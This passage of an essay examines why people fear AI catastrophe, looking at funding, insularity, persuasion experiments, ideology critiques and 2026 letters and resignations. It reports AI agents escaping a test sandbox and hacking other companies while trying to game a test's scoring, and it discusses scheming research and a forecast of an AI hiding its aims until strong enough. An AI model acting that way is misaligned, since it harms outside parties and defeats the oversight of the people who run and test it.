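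At the start, the belief came before the money. Yudkowsky feared AI by about 2002, when hardly anyone would pay for work on it, and Open Philanthropy made its large grants only after Karnofsky had changed his mind. Transformer says that federal agencies have shown little interest in funding alignment research, and that effective altruists dominate the field partly because they took it up early.

Once the money arrived, it could spread the belief. Donors close to EA pay for programmes such as MATS, which pairs new alignment researchers with mentors. Applications to MATS have risen about twentyfold in three years. Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the special issue that included Ahmed's study, told Hendrix that EA and longtermist nonprofits spend $10 million a year on fellowships in the US Congress. Some computer science professors used Future Fund money to take a semester off teaching and, according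 to Ahmed, thought of it as just another grant. They may have become more interested in AI risk without meaning to join a movement.

The collapse of FTX is a rough test of whether people worried about AI mainly because someone paid them to. If so, losing EA's second-largest donor should have reduced the worry. Ahmed remembers asking her co-authors in 2022 why their study would matter if the whole community had dissolved a year later, but the community grew. This is only weak evidence against the funding explanation, because Open Philanthropy was still making grants and ChatGPT had just given people a new reason to think about AI.

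The most alarmed people do not seem to be the best paid, so the profit implied by the phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex" is probably not the whole explanation for their alarm. Ahmed told Overthink that the people who want to stop AI development altogether are "not particularly well funded". She contrasted the community's unpaid volunteers with people who might earn $400,000 a year working on alignment at Anthropic. According to Transformer, an average doctoral student in computer science gets about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI.

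Someone with a well-paid safety job at an AI company has a financial reason to believe that AI is dangerous enough to need safety researchers, but not so dangerous that the company should close. Companies may discourage alarm in other ways too. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that claims about how good AI would be had to meet a "much, much lower bar" than claims about its downsides. Financial incentives therefore seem to encourage moderate worry, and they cannot explain why MIRI's leaders put the risk above 90%.

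Outsiders need to know who paid for research to judge how independent it is. After one of Ahmed's talks, a philosopher asked whether the community had a culture of disclosure like the one for tobacco-funded research. Ahmed described the reverse, and told Hendrix that she and her colleagues had seen forum users advise one another not to mention links to EA. Open Philanthropy, however, disclosed Karnofsky's personal ties when it published its grant to OpenAI. Where people hide such links, readers will mistake connected opinions for independent ones.

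### Insularity and peer review

People in AI safety have unusually close personal ties. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, began as a project of the Alignment Research Center. Paul Christiano, who founded that centre and is a former housemate of Karnofsky, is now head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Transformer reports that he is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. METR has also hired people from Coefficient Giving and 80,000 Hours. These ties don't show that METR's tests are wrong, and Transformer's sources generally thought that people handled the conflicts of interest in good faith.

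The greater danger is that nobody notices a shared mistake. Researchers quoted in Transformer compare studies of "scheming", in which AI systems secretly pursue their own goals, to attempts about 50 years ago to teach apes language. They argue that researchers in both fields were sincere but likely to read too much into ambiguous behaviour. They add that most papers on scheming come from a small, tightly knit group who already expected very powerful AI soon. Samuel, a reporter at Vox, explains that these critics want better evidence because they take the risk seriously.

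Outside checks on alignment research seem to be rare. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, looked at ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. With so few papers, the true share citing such a check could be as high as 28%, and only one person assessed the papers. Nine of the ten openly discussed their own limitations. Navaie did not assess a matching set of ordinary AI papers in the same way, so the result does not show that alignment research is worse than other AI research in this respect.

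AI safety also has no peer-reviewed conference of its own. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares research on AI safety with research on AI ethics. It takes its ethics papers from two established conferences. For safety, it had to extend an earlier collection with papers from 35 organisations and various individuals, because the newest work often appears first as preprints or on LessWrong. Safety researchers can still submit to general machine learning conferences, and the earlier collection was mostly peer-reviewed.

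Peer review would be a weak safeguard anyway. Computer scientists review dense papers without pay, and so many now use chatbots to do it that a leading conference has condemned the practice. Researchers throughout machine learning publish preprints before review, whatever they think about AI catastrophe.

Ahmed's own study was also published in an unusual way. Jenna Burrell, the other editor of the special issue, told Hendrix that she gathered papers about power in AI that had not found a publisher elsewhere, and that the contributors then reviewed one another's work. Metcalf said that earlier reviewers had often found these papers too negative or too sweeping. People who fear AI catastrophe and their critics have both complained that mainstream computer scientists would not listen, and both have turned to sympathetic colleagues instead.

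That complaint was largely true for the safety researchers. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) opens by saying that no technical research agenda known to its authors explicitly discussed existential risk from AI at length. It adds that computer scientists had no culture of publishing assessments of the harm new technologies might do. A young researcher who wanted to study existential risk from AI had few academic colleagues to consult. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, compares the suspicion such people met to what you would feel towards "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion".

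Neglect by universities explains why worried researchers built their own institutions, but it is a weaker excuse for staying in them now. Saphra told Transformer that safety has become a "super, super hot topic" and that universities have no shortage of interested students. In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons safety researchers outside academia gave him for not publishing in the usual places. They said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and that they were too busy, not that universities had turned them away.

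Some researchers skip outside review for a more serious reason, which is that it is slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety group Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. If superintelligence is two years away, waiting for reviewers could be a big mistake. But this argument depends on the forecast being right, and researchers who skip review because they expect disaster soon also lose a chance to find out if they are wrong.

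## Do outsiders come to share the worry?

If effective altruists and rationalists worry mainly because they heard the arguments first, outsiders should start to worry when they hear the same arguments or see evidence for them. If the worry depends on unusual habits of thought or loyalty to friends, most outsiders should stay unconvinced however long they study the question.

Sceptics who spent weeks arguing with believers barely changed their views, but some prominent outsiders became worried after watching AI systems improve.

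### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a project that brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people worried about AI in April and May 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it to find out why the two sides in its earlier Persuasion Tournament had failed to convince each other. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts, all of whom had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The institute found the worried group partly through effective altruists, including staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project.

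The organisers asked the sceptics to start by reading a series of essays by Karnofsky. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, summarised that person's views, and then looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their minds. They also argued on an online forum, and most sceptics attended question sessions with AI risk experts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

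| Median answer | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI surpasses people at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
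| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

"Existential catastrophe" meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the world's population below a million or its economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. This is narrower than the usual definition, which also includes AI permanently ruling over a large and prosperous human population.

None of the worried participants raised their estimates. Six lowered them, mostly for reasons other than the sceptics' arguments. Three said that governments and the public had begun to take AI more seriously after GPT-4 came out. A fourth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived.

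Rosenberg and colleagues found that the two groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so these sceptics did not reject the case for worry because they were unfamiliar with it. But they were unusual outsiders, because the institute had picked people who were still sceptical after months in the tournament, which excluded anyone the arguments had already persuaded. People hearing the case for the first time might respond differently.

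### What kept them apart

Both groups expected AI to surpass people at most mental work this century. They disagreed about how soon AI would be far more capable than people in every relevant way, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard killing everyone would be, and how well society would respond.

The two groups also started from different comparisons. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group thought of the large mammals that died out after humans reached their continents. The worried group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics tended to distrust. Because both sides had studied the same case, this difference is some of the most direct evidence that trust in long arguments affects how much people worry about AI. But only 22 people took part, and the cause could run the other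 way, since finding one long argument convincing gives someone a reason to trust other long arguments more.

The gap was much smaller when the question covered 1,000 years and included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low wellbeing. Many sceptics also considered their own estimates worryingly high. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". As a group, though, the sceptics saw much less reason to act quickly.

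The sceptics said they would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous abilities. One of the most useful questions for narrowing the disagreement was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Yet participants' forecasts implied that learning the answer would, on average, reduce the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

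To show how much a good crux could matter, Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a sceptic who puts the risk at 1% and the chance of the crux happening at 20%. If it happens, the sceptic's estimate rises to about 3.4%, and if it doesn't, the estimate falls to about 0.4%. Even after more than tripling, the estimate would still be far below 20%.

Another highly informative crux for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues favour the explanation that participants would see such a change as a sign of important new evidence, but participants may simply follow people they trust. In either case, peers can sustain scepticism as well as worry.

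### Do experts worry less because they know less?

Many AI experts have never studied the arguments that the sceptical forecasters rejected. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. Field asked how well they knew several ideas from AI safety, including instrumental convergence and scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors).

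About 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it. Field writes in his abstract that only 21% had heard of it, but in his detailed results that is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

The experts who knew less about AI safety worried less. Of those less familiar with scalable oversight, 41% agreed that we can always turn off AI systems that behave badly, compared with 15% of those who knew the idea well or fairly well. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with it.

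Worry could also lead to knowledge, since people who fear AI have a reason to read about how to make it safe. Or both could come from a person's job. About 9% of the respondents were safety researchers, mostly from the Cambridge fellowship that supported Field's work. The safety researchers averaged 1.6 on a five-point scale of agreement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, while academics averaged 3.3.

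The few safety researchers in the sample could account for much of the pattern. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. Suppose safety researchers scored two points higher than everyone else on the five-point familiarity scale, and familiarity and worry were unrelated among the rest. With a typical spread of answers, the difference between the two groups would alone produce a correlation of about −0.19.

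A sceptic could also reverse Field's explanation. The most worried respondents were slightly less familiar with practical machine learning, so perhaps they worry because they know too little engineering. Field's figures support this explanation about as well as his own.

To see whether reading about the danger changes minds, Field randomly gave each respondent one of four short texts. Three were warnings about technology, including one by Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article that mentioned neither existential risk nor human-level AI. Respondents became slightly more worried on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. When Field asked what was implausible about the reading, one respondent answered, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." Only 87 people got past the reading stage, or about 22 per text, and people learn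 little about a subject in less than five minutes of reading. So the experiment can rule out only a large effect.

### Conversations, a lecture and headlines

Longer conversations may change outsiders' beliefs more. In February and March 2022, the researcher Vael Gates interviewed 97 people who worked on AI, 92 of them picked at random from those who had submitted papers to two leading conferences. Gates presented the standard arguments that AI poses an existential risk and asked what they thought. Five to six months later, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs.

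ChatGPT was not out yet, so it cannot have changed them. But a lasting effect does not necessarily mean more worry, because someone who came away with better objections could give the same answer. According to Field, Gates also observed that machine learning researchers prefer technical material by their colleagues to philosophical writing. Some experts may therefore dismiss the argument because of who makes it and how.

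A survey at Harvard in March 2026 suggests that newcomers are the easiest to persuade. Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk, then discussed it for about 35 minutes with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised objections. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience's mean estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

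That is what we would expect if many people are unworried only because they have not heard the case for worrying. But the audience was already unusually worried, and Soares and Kestin, who wrote the paper, had no comparison group that heard a different talk. They also questioned people straight after the event, when some may have felt they ought to agree with the speaker.

The best controlled evidence comes from three online experiments with 10,800 participants. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) showed people headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about it but no less concerned about immediate harms, which still worried them much more.

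A headline contains hardly any argument, so these participants cannot have become worried by working through the arguments about AI catastrophe. This weakens the idea that only people who enjoy long arguments can come to fear AI, but it also means that growing public concern is poor evidence that the arguments are good.

### What moved Hinton and Bengio

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are probably the best-known experts to have changed their minds. They shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun, and their careers began long before effective altruism existed.

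Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers. He said he had once thought machines more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years away, or more, but no longer did. He had also come to think that digital systems might learn better than brains, because thousands of copies of one model can each learn something different and share it immediately, while people have to teach one another slowly.

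Bengio says ChatGPT's abilities made him think human-level AI might arrive much sooner than he had assumed. He already knew some of the arguments about safety but had not taken them very seriously, partly, he thinks, because researchers like to feel good about their work.

Both men came to feel that an old argument was urgent because of something they saw AI do. Someone with ordinary habits of reasoning could respond the same way, and both men had professional reasons to resist the conclusion. Their change of mind is harder to attribute to friendship or funding than Karnofsky's.

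Hinton's and Bengio's concern is limited evidence of danger. Rapid progress supports the claim that very capable AI is coming, but it is much weaker evidence that such AI would seek power. LeCun watched the same progress with similar expertise and remains a sceptic. Hinton's and Bengio's reputations may also have persuaded many people who could not judge the argument. If so, those people's agreement adds little evidence beyond Hinton's and Bengio's own views.

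### "Pacing the Frontier" and the escaped agents

On 28 July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories that day, all at companies building the most advanced AI models. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, reported 1,324 a few days later. The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

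*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan 2026) reports that the workers wanted the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary, rather than to halt it immediately. OpenAI endorsed the idea in a statement quoted by the blogger Zvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, saying that the world would need to pace AI at "some point in the future". Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% could sign such a letter as readily as someone who puts it at 50%, because it makes sense to build these tools before knowing whether they will be needed.

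The letter followed a security breach involving OpenAI's AI agents. On 21 July, the company revealed that the agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two companies, Modal Labs and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it had forced OpenAI to pause training its models. He later said society might need time to adapt to AI's new abilities.

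The timing suggests that the incident brought in signatures, but the organisers may well have started earlier, since a week is not long to write a letter and get more than 1,100 people at rival companies to sign it. A signature also shows what someone supports now, not whether they changed their mind. An employee who had wanted slower development for years would have had little reason to ask their own company to slow down alone and lose ground to its competitors. An industry-wide letter to the government gave such employees a safer way to call for a slowdown.

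Some of the signatories are probably not outsiders, since many early employees of Anthropic were effective altruists. Without a count of how many signatories have ties to the two movements, readers cannot tell from the total how far the worry has spread beyond them. The signatures do show that people whose salaries depend on advanced AI will publicly support preparations to slow it down.

The escape is closer to the evidence the sceptical forecasters asked for than anything available to them in 2023. The agents broke out of a test and attacked other companies without permission. But METR, which investigated the attack, concluded in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. This falls short of the crux, which required an AI system able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Asking the same 11 sceptics for new estimates would be a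 good way to check whether they meant what they said about evidence.

The incident cannot explain why Hinton and Bengio spoke out in 2023 or why Bernie Sanders met Yudkowsky and Soares at MIRI's offices in February 2026, because these events came before it. The incident may have strengthened public concern, but the latest polls also followed warnings from company insiders such as Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September.

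### Workers, churches and conservatives

Opposition to AI is spreading faster than fear of extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports that when advocacy groups tested messages about AI on 1,063 people, existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, and threats to jobs and children were the strongest. The test measured what might move people to act, so it doesn't show that they thought extinction was impossible.

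AI company employees also protest about other harms. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand urged their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI. The dispute was about mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, so even someone who thought superintelligence was a fantasy could have signed.

Many religious and labour critics also have concerns about AI that do not depend on it seizing power. Pope Leo XIV has spoken of AI as a challenge to human dignity, justice and labour, which are old concerns of Catholic teaching. Some workers oppose AI because it might replace them.

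At the 2025 National Conservatism conference in Washington, a psychology professor who also writes on the EA Forum tried to bring the worry to conservatives. He argued that superintelligence would ruin human survival, education, work, marriage and religion. He spent most of the talk on the last four, which his audience already cared about, because he had found that many people were oddly unconcerned about extinction.

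A few outsiders do adopt the whole argument. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* profiles John Sherman, a video producer from Baltimore who knew nothing about AI until he came across Yudkowsky's 2023 article in Time. He now runs a nonprofit that warns the public about extinction. He came to share the worry without first joining the community, though he got it from Yudkowsky.

Sherman seems to be unusual. A protest against the AI race in San Francisco in March 2026, where Soares spoke, drew a couple of hundred people at most. Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, told Transformer that talk of extinction would not bring hundreds of people to a protest, but concerns about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres could. He thinks people who care about these issues may also believe in the danger of extinction. The commentator Anton Leicht fears that a movement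 built on these issues would drop existential risk altogether.

The escaped agents' attack on Hugging Face may have given campaigners a way to connect present problems with future catastrophe. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious tested messages on groups of conservative and liberal men and women. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one story in favour of safety rules worked with every group. The story began with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved on to the Hugging Face attack, and then turned to future catastrophe. These were small groups reacting to prepared messages, so the result is better evidence of how to win support for rules than of what the participants expected AI to do.

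## Is the worry an ideology, and does its origin count against it?

Some critics think the fear of AI catastrophe is part of a larger world view whose followers would fear AI whatever the evidence. One version of this charge traces the fear to eugenics, and another treats it as a modern form of religious prophecy. In autumn 2026 the Trump administration made a cruder version of the charge, attacking effective altruism by name while others were calling for slower AI development.

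### Gebru and Torres's "TESCREAL" thesis

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the harms AI does today, and Émile Torres use the acronym TESCREAL for seven movements they think are really one: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The Extropians were the transhumanists of the 1990s mailing list. Singularitarians expect the Singularity and want to bring it about, and modern cosmists hope people will merge with machines and spread through space. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Gebru and Torres argue that the bundle descends from twentieth-century eugenics and now drives the race to build AI that can do anything a person can.

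The link to eugenics is the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in a 1957 essay and became president of Britain's Eugenics Society two years later. Early eugenicists wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children. Gebru and Torres describe a second wave of eugenics, including transhumanism, that would use genetic engineering and other technology instead.

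Gebru and Torres point to people, money and ideas as evidence for the later links. Yudkowsky and Bostrom each belonged to several of the movements, and a few very rich donors paid for much of the work. Many members share the hope that advanced AI will let vast numbers of people, some of them digital, live wonderful lives across the galaxy. Gebru and Torres also find the old prejudices in these movements. In a 1996 email to the Extropians' list, Bostrom wrote that black people were less intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur. He apologised in 2023. His 2002 paper on existential risks listed "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that less intelligent people would have more children, though he expected new technology to make the question irrelevant first.

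This kind of ancestry is little evidence that the worry is wrong. Huxley, a eugenicist, was also the first head of UNESCO and a founder of the World Wildlife Fund, and his eugenics is no reason to doubt that rhinos are endangered.

Even if Gebru and Torres are right about the lineage, it doesn't explain who fears AI catastrophe. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expects the Singularity to go well, belongs to the bundle they describe as clearly as Yudkowsky does. Yudkowsky was a transhumanist both when he wanted superintelligence as soon as possible and after he began to fear it. And most respondents to the 2022 EA Survey did not agree that the future's value lies mainly in digital minds.

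The thesis does help explain why people who think AI could kill everyone go on to build it, which simpler accounts leave open. Concern for future generations, or a habit of multiplying probabilities, would lead someone to pay for safety research but not obviously to start an AI company. A person who expects either extinction or something close to paradise has a strong reason to want control over how AI develops. But someone with no utopian hopes could make the same choice if they thought others would build AI anyway, and less carefully.

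Critics can also object to the movements' priorities without accepting the link to eugenics. In *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), the European advocacy group AlgorithmWatch says it takes long-term risks seriously but objects to treating superhuman AI as the sole focus. It also thinks longtermism and effective altruism have gaps when applied to AI's social and political effects. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the research institute Gebru founded, was harsher in PopSci's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning*, calling a 2023 warning about extinction "self-serving hype" and saying such talk distracts people from harms like exploited labour and stolen data. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi have since provided evidence against the distraction claim, at least for people who read only headlines.

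### The comparison with religious prophecy

In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the religion scholar Robert Geraci compared the AI futurism of writers such as Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec with ancient Jewish and Christian prophecy. He argued that believers in both traditions feel trapped in a flawed world, expect a perfect one to replace it, and look forward to living there in purified bodies. For Moravec and Kurzweil, the flawed world is biological and the purified bodies are machines that will hold our minds.

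Geraci wrote mainly about people who looked forward to the change. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests heavily in AI, applied the comparison to people who fear the change. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he called them an apocalypse cult and placed them in the Western tradition of millenarianism, the belief that a complete transformation of society is coming.

The resemblance to Christian prophecy is easy to see in "AI 2027", a forecast that Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist and prominent sceptic of AI catastrophe, quotes the darker of its endings in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). In that ending, a superintelligent AI seems to be on humanity's side and brings cures for most diseases, an end to poverty and worldwide stability. Then, in mid-2030, it kills almost everyone with biological weapons and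 sends drones after the survivors. Christian prophecy also has a false peace before the destruction.

But the forecasters' reason for predicting a false peace doesn't depend on religion. An AI too weak to defeat humanity would gain by seeming harmless until it was strong enough. This prediction follows from the general argument about goals and power, so a critic who finds it absurd needs to show which step of that argument fails, and pointing out its resemblance to scripture doesn't do that. Nuclear missiles are real, even though a nuclear war would look even more like the biblical apocalypse, with fire falling from the sky.

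A fairer comparison with religion is about how believers treat evidence. A religious group can survive a failed prophecy by reinterpreting it, and some critics think people who fear AI can do the same. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that there is "no standard argument to respond to" and no single text that the AI safety community accepts. The three founded Mechanize, and they open by saying that critics accuse their work of endangering the world. Carlsmith's report and the book by Yudkowsky and Soares are both detailed enough to criticise, but they make different arguments, so a critic who refutes one will meet people who say they always relied on the other.

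"AI 2027" makes a forecast specific enough to be proved wrong. When its authors published it, they considered 2027 the most likely year for the arrival of AI as capable as people, though their median estimates were somewhat later. Pinker remarked in November 2026 that 2027 was about six weeks away, but the killing in the story comes three years after such AI arrives. If it has not arrived by the early 2030s, people who accepted the forecast should trust its authors' methods much less.

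The religious reading is most useful for understanding how Yudkowsky's views changed. He went from expecting superintelligence to save humanity to expecting it to destroy humanity, but he still thought a single development would decide the future. Someone working only from probabilities might have given more weight to less dramatic outcomes, such as decades of AI that is useful, unreliable and occasionally dangerous. Geraci's pattern mostly leaves out those outcomes, as do many discussions of p(doom).

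### Jacob Coxon resigns

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, left Anthropic in the second week of September 2026. He wrote on X that both companies were racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He added that the people building the technology sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, supported him and put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* reports that Hinton called Hubinger's figure "not unreasonable" when the BBC asked him about it.

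In *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* on Noahpinion, the economics blogger Noah Smith names five researchers who had already left AI companies with warnings like Coxon's, starting with Hinton in 2023. Smith isn't sure why Coxon got so much more attention, but he suggests it may be because AI had just solved a famous problem in mathematics, because the attack on Hugging Face had alarmed people, or because AI had become much more capable. All three explanations are about events outside the rationalist community, so if Smith is right, the public was reacting to AI at least as much as to Coxon.

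Three days after the resignation, Dario Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay calling for a coordinated slowdown in AI progress. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis soon said they agreed. Barack Obama urged Democrats to focus on AI risk, and Bernie Sanders began drafting a ban on superintelligence, with 20-year prison sentences for people who worked on it.

Critics saw rationalist habits in what Coxon, Hubinger and their colleagues wrote. *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*, in Talking Points Memo, calls the AI researchers who trade estimates of the probability of extinction a "very, very strange niche community" and says most of them know very little about the fields from which they expect the catastrophe to come. That complaint is reasonable about someone who predicts a plague without knowing any biology, but it applies equally to anyone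 who is confident that AI could not cause one.

Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* goes further and interprets the posts using Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment that a LessWrong user posted in 2010. It imagines a future AI that punishes everyone who foresaw it and did not help build it. The safest course is therefore to start helping now. The writer argues that worried insiders want the public to accept AI as inevitable, which would move the debate from whether to build it to how. He has a point about researchers who say AI might kill everyone and then return to work on it. The argument fits Coxon badly, because Coxon quit, which is what the Basilisk is supposed to punish.

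Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of the AI companies, treated Coxon more carefully. Marcus disagreed with Coxon about timing and thought he was exaggerating what AI would soon do, but called his account a disconcerting and plausible first-hand view of the thinking at two leading companies. Coxon had worked at both, so he could observe their recklessness directly, but he could only predict what AI would do by the end of the decade.

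### "Americanism, not Effective Altruism"

The Trump administration reacted to the calls for a slowdown by attacking the movement it blamed for them. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reported on 15 September that senior administration figures had targeted effective altruism that week. Two days later Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, described an effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy.

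The Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, posted a promise that America would keep dominating AI, with a picture of Trump saluting and the words "Americanism, not Effective Altruism". In an internal White House memo, the movement was accused of "putting shrimp over families", apparently a reference to its work on farmed animals. Both phrases are appeals to reject a warning because of who gives it, rather than claims about what AI will do.

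David Sacks's phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex" is a little closer to an argument, because it suggests that donors, nonprofits and researchers have made an industry out of fear and now depend on it. That could be true of some people, but the most alarmed are not the best paid, and Yudkowsky was afraid before there was any such industry.

The administration was less united than its slogan suggested. In *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*, the podcast host Liron Shapira lists a Daily Beast report on a split over AI policy between Sacks and Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff. Within weeks of the first attacks, the largest AI companies went to the White House and promised to police themselves. Officials could therefore mock the people warning about AI and still act on part of the warning.

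The left also criticized effective altruism. Futrelle (2026) argued in *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, published in The Nation, that the movement's excesses were far worse than the "AI doomerism" Trump had condemned.

Peter Singer, whose 1972 argument inspired effective altruism, says in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz* that he first took the Pentagon's post for satire. He wonders how an administration that created a Department of Government Efficiency can object to effectiveness. He believes only the movement's concern with AI provoked the attacks, and he points out that Turing raised the danger decades before the movement existed.

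Singer (2026) returned to the subject on 20 October in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*, contrasting the memo's joke about shrimp with GiveWell's estimate that donations to the charities it recommends will save more than 340,000 lives. Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism had made a similar defence to AFP, citing the movement's spending on global health.

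These are good answers to the charge that effective altruists don't care about people, but they have no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. Someone can be right about mosquito nets and wrong about superintelligence. Believing a warning because generous people give it would repeat the administration's mistake of judging a warning by who gives it.

Singer also cites The Economist, which put effective altruism on its cover in October as "this century's biggest idea" and reported that most people who know its principles support it. The cover line and the accompanying article, on how the movement "conquered the world", are judgements about influence. An influential idea can still be partly mistaken, and readers who feared the movement's power could take the cover as a warning.

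### Pinker and Alexander exchange letters

The most detailed argument of the autumn was between Alexander and Pinker, who admire each other and agree on a good deal. On 20 September, Alexander challenged Pinker on X to a public debate about AI. Pinker had spent years criticising predictions of AI catastrophe, including in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. In 2023 he said that the people who worried about AI shared "a bad epistemic habit (not to mention membership)" with parts of the rationalist and EA communities, according to Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023). He meant the habit of reasoning abstractly through a long chain of doubtful assumptions.

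Alexander was angriest about a different kind of remark. He accused Pinker of saying, or helping others say, that people feared AI only because they were male and that nobody could trust them because they led "unconventional lifestyles". Those would be claims about where the belief came from, and Alexander considered them dirty attacks.

In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) turned down the debate on 26 September. He wrote that formal debates reward clever put-downs and reduce a complicated question to two sides, and that bets should be on checkable predictions, not on which speaker wins over an audience. He praised Alexander's integrity and apologised for any unintended offence. He still considered most of the "doomer scenarios" preposterous, but said attacking an idea was different from attacking a person.

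In his first argument, Pinker objected to treating intelligence as a quantity that rises from animals through people to an all-knowing machine. He wrote that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Pinker had discussed this before with the writer Richard Hanania in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"*. Hanania suggested that years of arguing about IQ had led people to imagine a single scale of intelligence across species and machines.

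Pinker also thought that the best-known scenario, in which an AI turns everything into paperclips, rests on confusing intelligence with a desire to dominate and on assuming that the machine would pursue one goal fanatically. But according to IT之家's Chinese news summary of the letter, *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, he admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become and did not foresee how recklessly companies would release them. He takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly controlled AI agents seriously, and wants careful engineering, independent oversight and human control.

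Alexander, who had proposed a debate, replied by calling Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable". He answered the argument about intelligence by saying that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense of the word, and that GPT-9 will probably be more intelligent than GPT-6. He also quoted Pinker's doubts from 2019, 2022 and 2023 about whether such models would keep improving. One of the mistakes discussed in those exchanges was a failure to add one trophy to two, a sum GPT-4 could do easily.

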